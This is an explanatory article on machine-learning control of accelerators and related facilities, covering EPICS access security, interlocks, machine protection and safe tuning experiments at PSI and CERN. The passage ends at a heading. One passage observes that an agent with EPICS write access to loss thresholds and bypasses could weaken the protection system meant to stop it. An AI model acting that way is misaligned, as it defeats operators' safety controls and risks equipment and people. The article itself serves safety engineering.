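# Machine-learning control of scientific facilities: accelerators, tokamaks, beamlines and self-driving laboratories

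## How scientific facilities are controlled and protected

A particle accelerator uses radio-frequency fields to accelerate charged particles to high energy and magnets to steer and focus them. A synchrotron light source is an accelerator that keeps electrons circling in a ring, where they emit intense X-rays for experiments at surrounding stations called beamlines. A tokamak uses magnetic coils to confine hot plasma for fusion research. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots perform them, and the results guide the next choice. People have long run such facilities through control software, and machine-learning systems now set some of the values that operators and fixed programs used to set. The harm a bad setting can do depends largely on what lies between the software and the hardware, much of which predates the use of neural networks at these facilities.

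A mistake in controlling a facility usually wastes time. At the Advanced Light Source (ALS), a synchrotron at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, any interruption of the beam causes at least 30 minutes of downtime and possibly several hours, according to Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*. One wrong magnet setting can interrupt the beam, which disrupts dozens of experiments at once because the ring feeds more than 40 beamlines. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, a mistake can also damage the hardware. Each beam stores about 360 megajoules, roughly the energy of 86 kilograms of TNT, and *Introduction to Machine Protection* (2016) warns that a single accident that damages vital parts could stop operation for years.

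### From the screen to the magnet

Many accelerators run on EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, an open-source set of tools for building a control system out of many networked computers. Its servers, called input/output controllers (IOCs), read the sensors and command the devices. Operator screens, scripts and archiving programs are clients that send requests to the IOCs over the network. The Advanced Photon Source near Chicago has 800 IOCs, according to the EPICS project.

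A client reads or writes process variables, which are named channels that each read a sensor or set a device. Jefferson Lab (2020), an accelerator laboratory in Virginia, gives the example of a temperature reading that comes with its unit, operating range and alarm values. The ALS has more than 230,000 process variables. A setpoint is a value that a device should reach, such as a magnet current.

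Suppose an operator at an EPICS facility wants to raise the current in a focusing magnet from 100 to 102 amperes. The operator types 102 into a field on the screen, and the program sends the IOC a request to write 102 to the magnet's setpoint. An optimization script, or a language model with network access, would send the same request.

The IOC can refuse the request at this point if the facility has turned on access security. EPICS's *IOC Access Security* describes rules based on the user's name, the computer that sent the request, the field it would change, and the state of the machine. In the manual's example, engineers may change ordinary settings of a linear accelerator only while it is out of operation, operators may change them at any time, and high-voltage supplies have tighter rules.

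This protection is optional, does not cover writes that start inside the IOC itself, and accepts the user name sent by the client program without checking it. Its designers did not try to stop a "sophisticated saboteur" and left that job to network and physical security. A machine-learning system's access therefore depends largely on the account it runs under. The IOC can confine the system to a few devices if it has its own user name, but a system running under an operator's name can change whatever that operator can.

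The IOC then applies software limits. It keeps the setpoint in a record, which can also hold upper and lower drive limits, a maximum change per update, and alarm thresholds. According to the EPICS reference manual, the IOC first clips the value to the drive limits, then limits the change from the previous output, converts amperes into the raw number that the hardware expects, and sends it.

Clipping changes an out-of-range value to the nearest limit instead of rejecting it. In a 2002 exchange on the EPICS mailing list, one user described a device with limits of 0 and 10 that is set to 0.5. The operator means to enter 0.6 but accidentally enters 60, and the device moves to 10. The user proposed an option to reject such values, but the reference manual describes only clipping. An optimizer that records the value it requested instead of the value the device reached would then work from false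 data.

Clients can also write to the fields that hold the limits. EPICS gives these fields a stricter access level than the setpoint, but when access security is off, anyone who can change the current can also change its limit.

The command then reaches the magnet's power supply, which accelerator engineers call a power converter. Its controller measures the actual current, compares it with the 102-ampere reference and adjusts the voltage until they match, typically to about one part in 100,000 of the maximum current, according to *Requirements for Power Converters* (Burnet, 2016). The controller can also have its own limits, which apply whatever the IOC sent. *Controls and Interfaces* (King, 2016) describes a CERN design that keeps the voltage command between a minimum and a maximum and restricts how fast it may change.

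### Interlocks

Unlike these limits on commands, an interlock responds to the condition of the equipment. It automatically stops the beam, pulse or device when a monitored signal leaves its permitted range. For an ordinary magnet, Burnet lists water flow, a thermostat and a red button as interlock inputs. Superconducting magnets need more elaborate protection because they can suddenly lose their superconductivity. When a magnet interlock trips, the power converter shuts off. *A Control System of New Magnet Power Converter for J-PARC Main Ring* (2018) reports that in a test for J-PARC, a proton accelerator in Japan, the converter's switching pulses stopped within 10 microseconds of the interlock signal. The current takes longer to die away because the energy stored in the magnet coil has to be removed.

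Interlocks can be hardware or software, and Egiyan's *FDC EPICS Interlock* describes both on one detector at Jefferson Lab. A hardware interlock read a relay on the detector's cooling unit and cut the power supply if the unit was off. Nothing acted on the temperature, though, and the cooling unit had run above 30 °C and below freezing without a trip. Egiyan quickly wrote a software interlock in EPICS that cut the supply when the reported flow or temperature left its range, but wanted the rule to run on a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer for jobs of this kind. A software interlock is easy to add, but it works only as long as the program, the IOC and the network between them do.

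### Machine protection

The 102 amperes could pass every check and still be the wrong value. The magnet would be healthy and the water would flow, but the beam would drift off course until particles struck the machine, heating it or making it radioactive. This is called beam loss. The machine protection system is responsible for stopping it, using interlocks that protect equipment from damage and are separate from the tuning software.

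*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) describes the machine protection system at the Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS), an X-ray laser at SLAC in California. LCLS fires up to 120 pulses a second, so the system has 8.3 milliseconds to detect a fault and shut off the beam before the next pulse. Thirty-two electronic units along the machine collect the sensor signals, compare the analogue ones with thresholds, and report faults over a private network to a central processor. The processor sends back a permit 360 times a second, and each permit lets the beam through for 1/360 of a second. If no permit arrives, the units stop the beam, so a crashed processor or a cut cable also shuts it off.

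The system can reduce the pulse rate when beam losses exceed a lower threshold. If losses exceed a higher threshold, it shuts the beam off until someone resets the system by hand. It cannot raise the pulse rate above what the operators requested.

The reasons for separate hardware predate machine learning in control rooms, and the most obvious is speed. CERN builds its beam interlock system from custom electronics because, according to *Machine Protection, Interlocks and Availability* (2017), industrial products could not react fast enough over the distances involved. At CBETA, a test accelerator at Cornell University, the fast shutdown closes a laser shutter in under a microsecond. The *CBETA Design Report, Cornell-BNL ERL Test Accelerator* (2017) also requires a complete "equipment ready chain", including magnet supplies, before the shutter may open.

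The other reason to separate protection from control is that a single fault could disable both. Carrone gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up in 1996 after its two guidance units, with identical hardware and software, hit the same number-conversion error and shut down one after the other. A protection system that ran on the control system's computers could fail in the same way, just as the control system was sending a bad command. Testing cannot rule this out, because software faults are design errors and no amount of testing proves that none remain. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety electronics, therefore favors protection that is separate from the equipment's control system.

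Because of this separation, the system also acts regardless of who or what sent the command. Its inputs, such as loss monitors, valve positions, water flow and the status of magnet supplies, don't identify the sender. The same 8.3-millisecond limit applies whether a neural network or an operator missteers the beam.

The separation is incomplete, however. At LCLS, the loss thresholds are set through EPICS. Operators can also bypass a fault input by selecting it on an EPICS display, marking it OK and entering a duration, such as 24 hours for a flow switch. The system logs and times each bypass and alerts the operator when it expires. Facilities have good reasons for such features. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), on a possible successor to the LHC, plans for certain interlock channels to be masked at low beam intensity or energy because operators need this to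 set up the machine. But an agent whose EPICS write access includes the thresholds and bypasses could in principle weaken the system that is supposed to stop it.

Machine protection also does not prevent interruptions, which are the most common problem. Even a trip that works perfectly causes one, and at the ALS it lasts half an hour or more. Protection systems also do not trip when a setting spoils a measurement without losing any beam.

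### Personnel protection

The personnel protection system keeps people away from radiation, high voltage and moving machinery. At LCLS, a beam containment system, separate from machine protection, keeps beam and radiation out of areas where people may be. Safety engineers build such systems so that a loss of power or of a signal trips them.

In Carrone's comparison, personnel protection is generally stricter than machine protection. Engineers may load its program only over a local connection, whereas they can load machine protection code over the controls network. If someone loads the wrong personnel protection program, the mismatch with the hardware configuration forces a shutdown, a safeguard that machine protection lacks. However, the operator displays of both systems are open to accidental or malicious changes from the controls network.

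Personnel protection can also act on a single magnet. Jefferson Lab's *Danfysik Supplies* lists the interlocks on a magnet power supply, which include door switches, the laboratory's personnel safety system (PSS), and thermal and water-flow switches. An open door can therefore switch the magnet off, regardless of its setpoint.

### Optimizers, policies and agents

A Bayesian optimizer searches for good settings. It uses the settings tried so far and their results to model how the result depends on the settings and how uncertain that model is, then proposes the next setting to try. Every step has to wait for the hardware to settle and for a measurement, so the search can go no faster than the machine. The optimizer doesn't have to control the hardware directly. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a beamline platform on which an outside program can suggest the parameters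 of the next scan, and the control software runs it. Such searches are still some way from routine at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4, on which setting a magnet current by hand is Level 0. Most automation at Fermilab is at Level 1 or below, while scans with online optimization, at Level 2, have largely stayed in development under expert supervision.

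A reinforcement-learning policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps current sensor readings directly to commands. Its developers train it beforehand by trial and error, often on a simulation, to maximize a numerical reward. In use, each decision takes one pass through the network, without any search, which can be fast enough for control loops that run thousands of times a second. No person can approve commands at that rate, so any check must be automatic or happen before the policy starts. The required speed also limits where the controller can run. Fermilab's plan puts loops faster than 10 microseconds on hardware beside the machine and allows slower ones on central servers.

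A language-model agent takes a request in ordinary language, looks up documents and data, and produces plans, code and calls to software tools. It reads the result of each call and continues until the task is finished. It works in seconds to minutes, which is slow enough for a person to read a command before it runs, and the agent at the ALS needs an operator's approval for every write. Of these systems, its actions are the hardest to limit in advance, because an agent that writes its own code can attempt anything its tools and account allow, whereas an optimizer searches a fixed set of settings and a policy has a fixed set of outputs.

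### Four questions for every case

A system's permission scope is the set of devices it may control, the range of values it may set and the operations it may perform. In the magnet example, access rules and drive limits define the operator's scope. A facility can give software a narrower scope.

An operator may start the machine-learning system for one task, or a conventional controller may give it control of the magnets partway through a pulse. Returning control matters as much, because something has to be ready to take over when the system stops or fails.

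Safeguards on a machine-learning controller range from clipping a value it requests to dumping the beam. It matters whether a safeguard is in hardware or software, and whether the controller can alter it.

LCLS stores its protection messages separately from its ordinary logs so that none are lost. King describes power-converter controllers that keep a rolling log of events around a trip, including commands from higher-level control systems. Logs like these can show that a command arrived and what the equipment did next. An audit log for a learned controller or an agent would also need to record what the system read, what it proposed, and which of its requests were refused.

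## Two ways of tuning the PSI proton accelerator within its interlocks

The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Villigen, Switzerland, runs the High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA), which has operated since 1974 and delivers the world's most intense continuous proton beam. Researchers have tested two kinds of learning software on it. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes an optimizer that predicts which settings would trip the machine and avoids them. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that learned partly by setting off interlocks. In both experiments people started every run, whereas the CERN controller in the next section retunes beams without a request.

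HIPA accelerates protons in three stages. A high-voltage accelerator brings them to 0.87 MeV, a cyclotron called Injector 2 takes them to 72 MeV, and a larger cyclotron takes them to 590 MeV. In a cyclotron, particles spiral outward through a magnetic field and gain energy on every turn. The beam's average power is 1.42 megawatts, so losing even 0.02% of it would deposit almost 300 watts in the machine.

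Beam loss also limits HIPA's performance. Operators tune the magnets by hand to keep the total loss low, and they must keep each loss monitor's reading below its own limit. If any reading exceeds its limit, the machine protection system stops the beam.

### Predicting a trip before trying a setting

The 2022 optimizer could adjust the currents of up to 16 quadrupoles (focusing magnets) in the line that carries protons into Injector 2, each within ±2 amperes, about the range operators use. These magnets act on the beam at its lowest energy, but they affect losses throughout the machine, because a badly shaped beam enters the cyclotron with stray particles at its edges that hit equipment further along.

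The optimizer was set to minimize a weighted sum of the readings from about 60 loss monitors. The weights corrected for the monitors' uneven spacing and for the fact that losses at low energy induce less radioactivity in the machine than losses at high energy.

Kirschner and colleagues also gave the optimizer 224 signals that could each interrupt the beam, mostly currents and temperatures at collimators (blocks that trim the edges of the beam) and readings from loss monitors. Each signal defines a constraint:

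g(x) = signal at setting x − trip limit

Here x is the full set of magnet currents, and g is negative when a signal is below its limit and positive when it exceeds it. The team divided each g by its limit to put all the signals on one scale, on which −1 means no signal and 0 means the signal is at its limit. Where a signal had a warning limit, they used that instead of the trip limit to leave some room for error.

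The optimizer estimates g at untried settings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to the measurements so far. For each setting, the model gives a mean, which is its best estimate of g, and a standard deviation, which is its uncertainty. The uncertainty is small close to a measured setting and grows with distance. How fast it grows depends on the length scale, an assumption about how far a magnet's current has to move before the signal changes much. The team set the length scale to a fifth of each magnet's range, or 0.8 amperes.

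The optimizer may try a setting only if, for every constraint,

mean + β × uncertainty ≤ 0

where β sets the degree of caution. Suppose a loss monitor trips at 30 and β is 2. For one candidate setting the model predicts a reading of 22 ± 3. The cautious estimate is 22 + 2 × 3 = 28, so g is −2 and the optimizer may try it. For another candidate the prediction is 24 ± 4. The cautious estimate is 24 + 2 × 4 = 32, so g is +2 and the rule bars the setting, even though the best estimate is well below the limit.

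The choice of β strongly affects how cautious the safety rule is. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (Roussel, Edelen and colleagues, 2024) gives 2 as a default that works well when an optimizer weighs promising settings against uncertain ones. Kirschner and colleagues used 1 for their safety rule at HIPA. With β = 1, the barred setting above would score 24 + 4 = 28 and pass. If the model is right and its errors follow a normal distribution, a setting that only just passes has about a 16% chance of exceeding the limit with β = 1, and about 2% with β = 2.

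The team's recommended configuration partly compensates for this with a margin of 10% below the limit. In the example, the cautious estimate would have to stay below 27, which rules out the setting again. The margin also allows for measurement noise, because the model predicts the average reading and a single noisy reading can still exceed the limit.

The optimizer usually picks the permitted setting with the best optimistic estimate of the target, which favors settings that are predicted to do well or whose results are uncertain. Sometimes it instead picks a setting at the edge of the permitted region. Measuring there reduces the uncertainty nearby, so the rule then permits settings it used to exclude, and the region grows outward from where the search began.

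The optimizer has to start from a setting known to be safe, which people supplied at HIPA. The team scaled the constraints so that any setting with no data near it counts as unsafe, so an optimizer with no data could not move. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a 2026 review, lists a known safe starting point as a key assumption for every variant of the approach.

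The permitted region can have any shape, and mapping it in 16 dimensions, one for each magnet, takes a lot of computation. The optimizer therefore searches along one line at a time, where it has to check only 300 candidate points. It takes a few measurements close to the best setting so far, uses them to estimate which direction improves the target fastest, and then makes ten measurements in that direction before choosing a new one. Operators can also see a plot of the predicted signals along the line, with the permitted stretch in green and the barred stretch in red. An expert who thinks the green stretch extends too far can shorten the length scale before the optimizer continues.

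The team's preferred version also limits the step size, because the feedback systems that hold HIPA's beam steady can't follow abrupt changes. Each trial can differ from the current best setting by at most 10% of the allowed range, or 0.4 amperes for one magnet.

### What happened at low and full current

The team began at 100 µA, about a twentieth of the production current, with five magnets they had deliberately detuned. They compared the safe optimizer with three methods that do not account for the safety constraints. Nelder–Mead, a classic search method used at many accelerators, tripped the beam at step 12. Bayesian optimization without the safety rule tripped it at step 19. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, crossed a warning limit but did not trip the beam. All versions of the safe optimizer reduced the losses without an interruption, and the step-limited version that chose its own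 search direction did so fastest.

Without the step limit, the safe version took about 1.5 times as long to finish because the feedback systems needed longer to settle after each large move. Checking 224 constraints added only about 1.5 seconds of computing per step.

At full production current, about 1,930 µA, the team used all 16 magnets and did not detune them, since that could have put the machine in a dangerous state. The search therefore started close to the optimum, with little room for improvement. CMA-ES tripped the beam, which ended its run after 50 steps. One of the safe versions, which adjusted one magnet at a time, also tripped the beam, and its run ended after 110 steps. The version that chose its own direction completed the task twice without a trip. Across all the HIPA experiments, this version matched or beat both CMA-ES and the loss level that human operators reach.

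Two clean runs are encouraging but limited evidence. The figure of 16 parameters and 224 constraints also needs qualifying, because the 16-magnet test used an earlier configuration that combined the 224 signals into a single constraint, the worst signal at each setting, and had no safety margin. This constraint is harder to model than any individual signal because it has a kink wherever a different monitor becomes the worst, and this kind of Gaussian process is suited to smooth changes. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that this made the model overconfident and caused the trip, though noise on a monitor close to its limit could also explain it. They recommend a larger margin and a shorter length scale. They had used a more conservative configuration of that kind in the five-magnet test at low current, so neither test combined the cautious settings with the more demanding conditions.

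According to Roussel and colleagues, most violations in constrained Bayesian optimization come early, because the model has few measurements of the constraints. After one measurement, the model's predictions depend almost entirely on the assumed length scale. If that is too long, one good reading leads the model to classify a wide region as safe, and the next trial violates a constraint. Kirschner and colleagues show this in a synthetic example. Roussel and colleagues recommend starting from a valid setting and exploring cautiously around it, or giving the model prior information about the constraints.

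The trip at full current doesn't fit this pattern. It came at the end of a run of about 110 steps, when the model had plenty of data, so more measurements do not fix a model that has the wrong shape or underestimates the noise.

A trip also leaves a gap in the optimizer's data, because HIPA's machine protection stops the beam before the software registers the measurement. Neither the optimizer nor the researchers can then tell from the data how far the signal exceeded its limit.

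### Limits that hold when the model is wrong

Some safe optimizers replace the length scale with a firmer assumption. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes one that requires the user to know an upper bound on how steeply a signal can change. If a monitor reads 22, trips at 30 and can rise by at most 10 per ampere, any move of less than 0.8 amperes is safe, whatever the model predicts. The same review notes that researchers reported safety violations in 2019 after setting the parameters of a Gaussian process wrongly, so the concern is not limited to HIPA.

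More recent work on other accelerators relies heavily on small steps and narrow ranges, which don't require a model of the constraints. At SuperKEKB, an electron–positron collider in Japan, the tool described in *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) starts with a small search region and widens it only in directions that improve injection. It moves to each new setting in small steps, since an abrupt change might abort the beam.

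The linear accelerator at LANSCE, the neutron science center at Los Alamos, has even tighter limits. *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (2026) combines Bayesian optimization with extremum seeking, which follows a drifting optimum through small continual adjustments. The researchers chose this combination partly because it guarantees a maximum step size. On the live machine, they limited steps to 0.05 degrees in the phase of the accelerating field and 0.02% in its amplitude to comply with existing safety guidelines. They also cut the total range from ±3 degrees in simulation to a range of 1 degree, and fixed one phase because operations staff considered it an unnecessary degree of freedom.

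Another option is to have the optimizer tune fewer settings. At ISAC, a rare-isotope facility in Canada, *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (2026) calculates the focusing magnet settings from a physics model and uses Bayesian optimization only for the steering corrections. This reduces the number of steps by up to a factor of four to six compared with optimizing everything. If a trip occurs, the system automatically inserts a Faraday cup, a metal cup that catches the beam near its source.

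### Training a policy on the live cyclotron

The 2025 experiment aimed for a policy that could keep correcting the machine for hours, whereas an optimizer solves one tuning problem and starts again for the next. Haj Tahar and most of the other lead researchers work for Transmutex, a Swiss company that wants to use proton accelerators to drive nuclear reactors that can't sustain a chain reaction on their own. The reactor's power would depend directly on the beam, so the accelerator would need to have far fewer and shorter interruptions than HIPA has.

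The campaign ran on Injector 2 from 28 April to 8 May 2025. The policy controlled 14 values: the currents in 12 trim coils, which make local corrections to the magnetic field, the current in the main coil, and the voltage of one of the resonators that accelerate the protons. It also read 14 values, including readings from two loss monitors, the extracted beam current, two temperatures and eight measurements of beam phase. The phase is the timing of the protons relative to the oscillating voltage. Protons that arrive at the wrong moment gain too little energy and drift off course. The software ran on a dedicated Linux server and read and wrote these values through EPICS.

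Each step took 10 seconds. The beam phase normally needs about 60 seconds to settle after a change in the main coil, but Haj Tahar and colleagues shortened this by overshooting, which made training several times faster. To raise the current by 0.05 amperes, for example, the software raised it by 0.10 amperes, waited seven seconds and then lowered it by 0.05.

The team trained at 20 µA, a hundredth of the 2 mA that operators used when setting up the machine. That was enough current for reliable phase readings, but a mistake would deposit little power. At 72 MeV, the beam carries about 1.4 kilowatts at 20 µA and 144 kilowatts at 2 mA. The researchers had also scanned the main coil and the resonator voltage by hand to find ranges that left some margin before the interlocks would trip.

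The reward had three parts:

reward = beam quality − trim-coil use − interlock penalty

The beam-quality term was 0 for a perfect beam and could fall to −1. Half of it measured how far the eight phases were from their reference values, with most weight on the probes near the exit of the cyclotron, where errors do the most damage. The other half measured beam loss. Under the team's formula, an excess loss of 30 nanoamperes, the warning threshold, lowered the term by about 0.38, and no loss could lower it by more than 0.5. Only the large, separate interlock penalty made a very large loss score much worse than a large one. The trim-coil term discouraged the policy from using many local corrections to compensate for a bad main setting.

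In each training attempt, the software put the machine in a starting condition and the policy made up to 40 adjustments. The attempt ended early if the reward rose above −0.08, the team's threshold for a well-tuned beam. Resetting the machine between attempts took about 40 seconds. The TD3 learning algorithm used the results to improve the policy. The team counted the policy as converged once every attempt reached the threshold within ten adjustments, which took under two minutes of machine time.

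Under its safety rule, the optimizer estimates the loss before it tries a setting. The interlock penalty, by contrast, changes the policy's behavior only after the policy has caused an interlock, so the policy must cause some interlocks to learn from it.

### Rollback and safe mode

HIPA's standard protection systems stayed in place during the campaign, and the team added three kinds of interlock for the learning software. The first responded to invalid or out-of-range phase readings, the second to losses above set thresholds or undefined loss signals, and the third to an extracted current more than 20% from its nominal value. Treating missing or invalid readings as faults is sensible because a learned controller would otherwise act on bad data.

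The software first responded by rolling back to the last valid action, with a small random change so that the policy would not keep returning to the same bad settings. If the beam did not recover within a set time, a second interlock halted the policy and kept the system in a safe mode until the extracted current had been steady to within 20% for at least 40 seconds.

Rollback restores an earlier command, but the machine may take a while to follow. The main coil needs 10 seconds to settle even with overshooting, and temperatures may have drifted since the old setting last worked, so a second stage is important. The stated condition for leaving safe mode is a beam measurement, with no mention of operator approval. This is more permissive than the machine protection at LCLS, where a serious beam loss keeps the beam off until someone resets the system by hand. Operators would have more reason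 to want a say in the restart during a longer run at high power.

The software logged the time and cause of each interlock, and whether it was single or double. The team could therefore trace how the policy behaved around a fault. A research log is different from official fault reporting, which a later section covers.

### Counting the interlocks

The team trained policies for five configurations of the cyclotron. Changing the resonator voltages changes how much energy a proton gains per turn, and so how many turns it makes before it leaves. With fewer working resonators, the protons make more turns and the turns are closer together, which makes the beam harder to extract cleanly. The 60-turn configuration uses all four resonators, while the 89-turn configuration imitates a machine with two of them not working.

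| Turns | Working resonators | Time to convergence | Interlocks in training | Of these, after convergence | Interlocks in operator-led setup | Setup time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | 4.0 hours | 21 | 3 | no figure | no figure |
| 73 | 3 | 2.3 hours | 12 | 0 | 3 | 10 minutes |
| 74 | 3 | 5.8 hours | 51 | 3 | 3 | 9 minutes |
| 89 | 2 | 0.9 hours | 0 | 0 | 7 | 47 minutes |
| 60 | 4 | 2.1 hours | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 minutes |

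The training runs in the table set off 88 interlocks, seven of them after convergence. The operators set off 13. These results don't show that the policy was about seven times as dangerous as the operators, or that it did better than they did at 89 turns.

The operators had the harder job in some respects. They were changing the machine from one configuration to another, sometimes by moving collimators or the device that extracts the beam, whereas the policy trained on a configuration that they had already made to work. They also optimized the machine at 2 mA, where the same error puts a hundred times as much power into it as at the 20 µA used for training. But the policy explored for hours, starting from a new condition every few minutes, while the operators needed 47 minutes at most. The two columns also may not count the same events, because the training figures probably include the team's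 extra interlocks, such as those for an invalid phase reading, which need not have stopped the beam.

It is fairer to compare the policy before and after it converged. The 72-turn run lasted 960 steps and converged after 535. It averaged about one interlock every 30 steps before convergence and one every 140 afterwards. At 74 turns, the rate fell from about one every 23 steps to one every 128. Training clearly helped, but a converged policy still set off interlocks occasionally while training continued.

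The starting point for training also made a large difference. For 72 and 60 turns, the policy started from random values. For 73 turns, the researchers pretrained it on a surrogate model, a neural network that had learned from 63 days of archived operating data how the beam phases respond to the controls. That policy converged faster and more smoothly than one trained from scratch on the same configuration. For 74 turns, they started with the finished 73-turn policy, but this run was the slowest and had by far the most interlocks. The extra turn had changed the beam's behavior near the exit so much that what the policy had learned at 73 turns didn't help.

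The paper gives conflicting accounts of the 89-turn result. Its summary table marks the run with no interlocks as pretrained. The text attributes the same result, convergence in 114 steps with no interlocks, to a policy trained from scratch, and describes the pretrained policy as unstable and slow at 89 turns. The text is probably right, since the conclusion also describes pretraining as a hindrance in this configuration. From the table alone, a reader would conclude that pretraining makes live training safer, which the text contradicts.

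The surrogate had predicted held-out archive data almost perfectly, so accuracy on past operation did not guarantee that it would help in an unusual configuration. Because it predicted only phases, not losses, pretraining could not directly teach the policy which settings would lose beam. The summary table has one row per configuration, so it omits the second runs at 73 and 89 turns and any interlocks they caused. The campaign's total may therefore be higher than 88 interlocks.

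### Overnight runs and higher currents

After a day's training, the team left the policy in control through the evening and night, for about 12 hours at a time. The policy applied what it had learned without further learning or experimenting. The team reports these runs for 74, 89 and 60 turns. The software occasionally disturbed the controls at random to imitate a drifting machine, and the policy corrected each disturbance. No interlocks occurred in any of these runs.

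This is the strongest result of the campaign, and it fits the stated aim. Haj Tahar and colleagues say that operators generally changed configurations faster than the policy could learn them, and that the policy was not intended to replace operators for that job. Instead, it made steady corrections afterwards, at hours when a person would have to keep making the same small adjustments.

During the night at 74 turns, beam losses rose slowly until morning. The reward stayed above its threshold of −0.08, so every correction still counted as a success. About 30 minutes of retraining the next day brought the losses back to nearly zero. The team used a stricter threshold of −0.06 for the other two configurations, and losses stayed low. Those configurations also differed in other ways, so the threshold may not be the only reason. No interlock would have reported the drift at 74 turns, because the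 losses never reached a limit.

The last test raised the current in stages to 800 µA, or about 58 kilowatts, in the 60-turn configuration. The team did not retrain the policy, which had been trained only at 20 µA. At each level the software moved the controls to random values, and the policy recovered in at most five steps. At 300 µA it cut the losses from 95 nanoamperes to 0.3 in three steps, and at 800 µA from 23.3 to 0.3 in five.

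The paper reports that these tests triggered no interlocks, but this covers only the policy's own actions. Above 300 µA, the random reset sometimes produced an unsafe combination of settings and triggered an interlock before the policy could act. The researchers narrowed the permitted ranges and reduced the maximum step, after which recovery was stable. They describe the problem as minor, but it shows that a safety assessment has to include the ordinary scripts around a learned controller, such as the reset routine.

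The maximum of 800 µA is also well short of the 2 mA at which operators set up each configuration. In the team's measurements, the beam starts to widen faster at around 1 mA, where the protons' mutual repulsion becomes important. It is not known whether the policy would work at these higher currents. The campaign also did not test recovery within a few seconds of a major hardware failure, which a reactor would require.

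### What each method guarantees

The 2022 method comes with a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, every setting the optimizer tries will satisfy every constraint, provided that the uncertainty estimates are valid. Kirschner and colleagues caution that the guarantee no longer holds if the machine responds in a way the model's assumptions don't cover. The theory also requires β to be derived from a required level of confidence, but they chose β = 1 in their experiments as a practical setting. The trip at full current showed that the rule can fail in practice.

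The guarantee is still useful because it covers a specific setting before anyone tries it, and its assumptions are explicit. An engineer can check whether the length scale is plausible, look at the predicted safe region, and increase the margin.

No comparable statement exists for the Injector 2 policy. Its ranges keep each of the 14 values within bounds, but the reset trips at high current showed that values that are each acceptable can be unsafe in combination. The interlock penalty makes harmful actions less likely as training goes on but doesn't rule any of them out. Rollback and safe mode limit how long a bad action lasts once an interlock detects it.

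In the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, Anzalone (November 2026) finds that existing accelerator deployments handle safety by penalizing violations, restarting the attempt after a violation, or clipping actions to a conservative range. None of them has formal safety guarantees. The survey's summary of results does not list the Injector 2 campaign, but the campaign relied on the same kinds of measures. Anzalone explains that formal guarantees are hard to provide because the constraints depend on how the machine responds, which is known only approximately.

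Operators might accept the weaker assurance because a trained policy can be quick and accurate. Anzalone reports a direct comparison on ARES, a research accelerator at the DESY laboratory in Germany, where a policy trained in simulation beat Bayesian optimization in most of 22 live trials and moved the magnets more smoothly. Because the policy explored in the simulator, it didn't need the trial and error on the real machine that was required at Injector 2. But this approach required a fast and accurate simulator and considerable engineering. Bayesian optimization remains the better choice for a new machine or one that changes often, and nobody has run the same comparison at HIPA.

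Researchers have proposed ways to set firmer limits on a policy. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the expected total of violations below a set limit, but individual actions can still trip the beam. A control barrier function is stricter because it checks each action before the machine receives it and alters any that would take the machine out of a defined safe region. This would give a learned policy the same kind of advance check that the optimizer has, but the check would also depend on an accurate model of how the machine responds.

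## The CERN controller that retunes LHC beams without being asked

In March 2025, CERN put a learned controller into service on the Proton Synchrotron (PS), one of the accelerators that feed the LHC. It adjusted the machine whenever beam quality fell below a set level, without an operator starting it. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (Wulff and Lasheen, 2026) describes how the controller works and how it became autonomous in stages. It performed well, but by March 2026 its developers had replaced it with a simpler conventional controller.

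### Splitting one bunch into three

Protons travel from the PS Booster to the PS, then to the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS) and finally to the LHC, which needs them in bunches 25 nanoseconds apart. To get this spacing, the PS splits each bunch from the Booster into three, then splits every bunch in two, twice over, to make twelve. The final bunches have to be nearly identical: their intensities and lengths can vary by only 3% root-mean-square, or about ±10% in total.

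Radio-frequency cavities hold the bunches in place with an oscillating voltage. If the voltage oscillates seven times while the beam goes around the ring once, there are seven slots that can each hold a bunch. At 21 oscillations there are 21 slots. The triple splitting moves the beam from the first arrangement to the second, so that three slots replace each original one. In between, a voltage with 14 oscillations pushes particles out of the middle toward the two outer slots. At position θ around the ring, the total voltage is

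V₇ sin(7θ) + α V₁₄ sin(14θ + 180° + φ₁₄) + V₂₁ sin(21θ + φ₂₁)

The controller can change three values in this formula: the phases φ₁₄ and φ₂₁, which shift the second and third waves relative to the first, and the factor α, which scales the middle voltage. Ideally both phases are 0 and α is 1. A phase error makes the splitting lopsided. If α is too high, too few particles stay in the middle bunch, and if it is too low, too many do.

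Operators could set φ₁₄ to within about half a degree, φ₂₁ to within a few degrees and the voltage to within 1%, but this took a long time because the settings interact. If the voltage is wrong, the phases that look best are also wrong, and they produce bunches that match in intensity or length but not both. The later splittings, which divide each bunch in two, are much easier because each depends on a single phase and the imbalance is proportional to the phase error. Earlier attempts to automate the triple splitting used conventional optimizers, which converged too slowly for routine use.

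Wulff and Lasheen borrowed a shortcut from manual tuning. They correct the phases first, using only the two outer bunches, because the difference between those bunches depends on the phases and barely on the voltage. They then adjust the voltage until the middle bunch matches the others.

### A coarse correction, then fine steps

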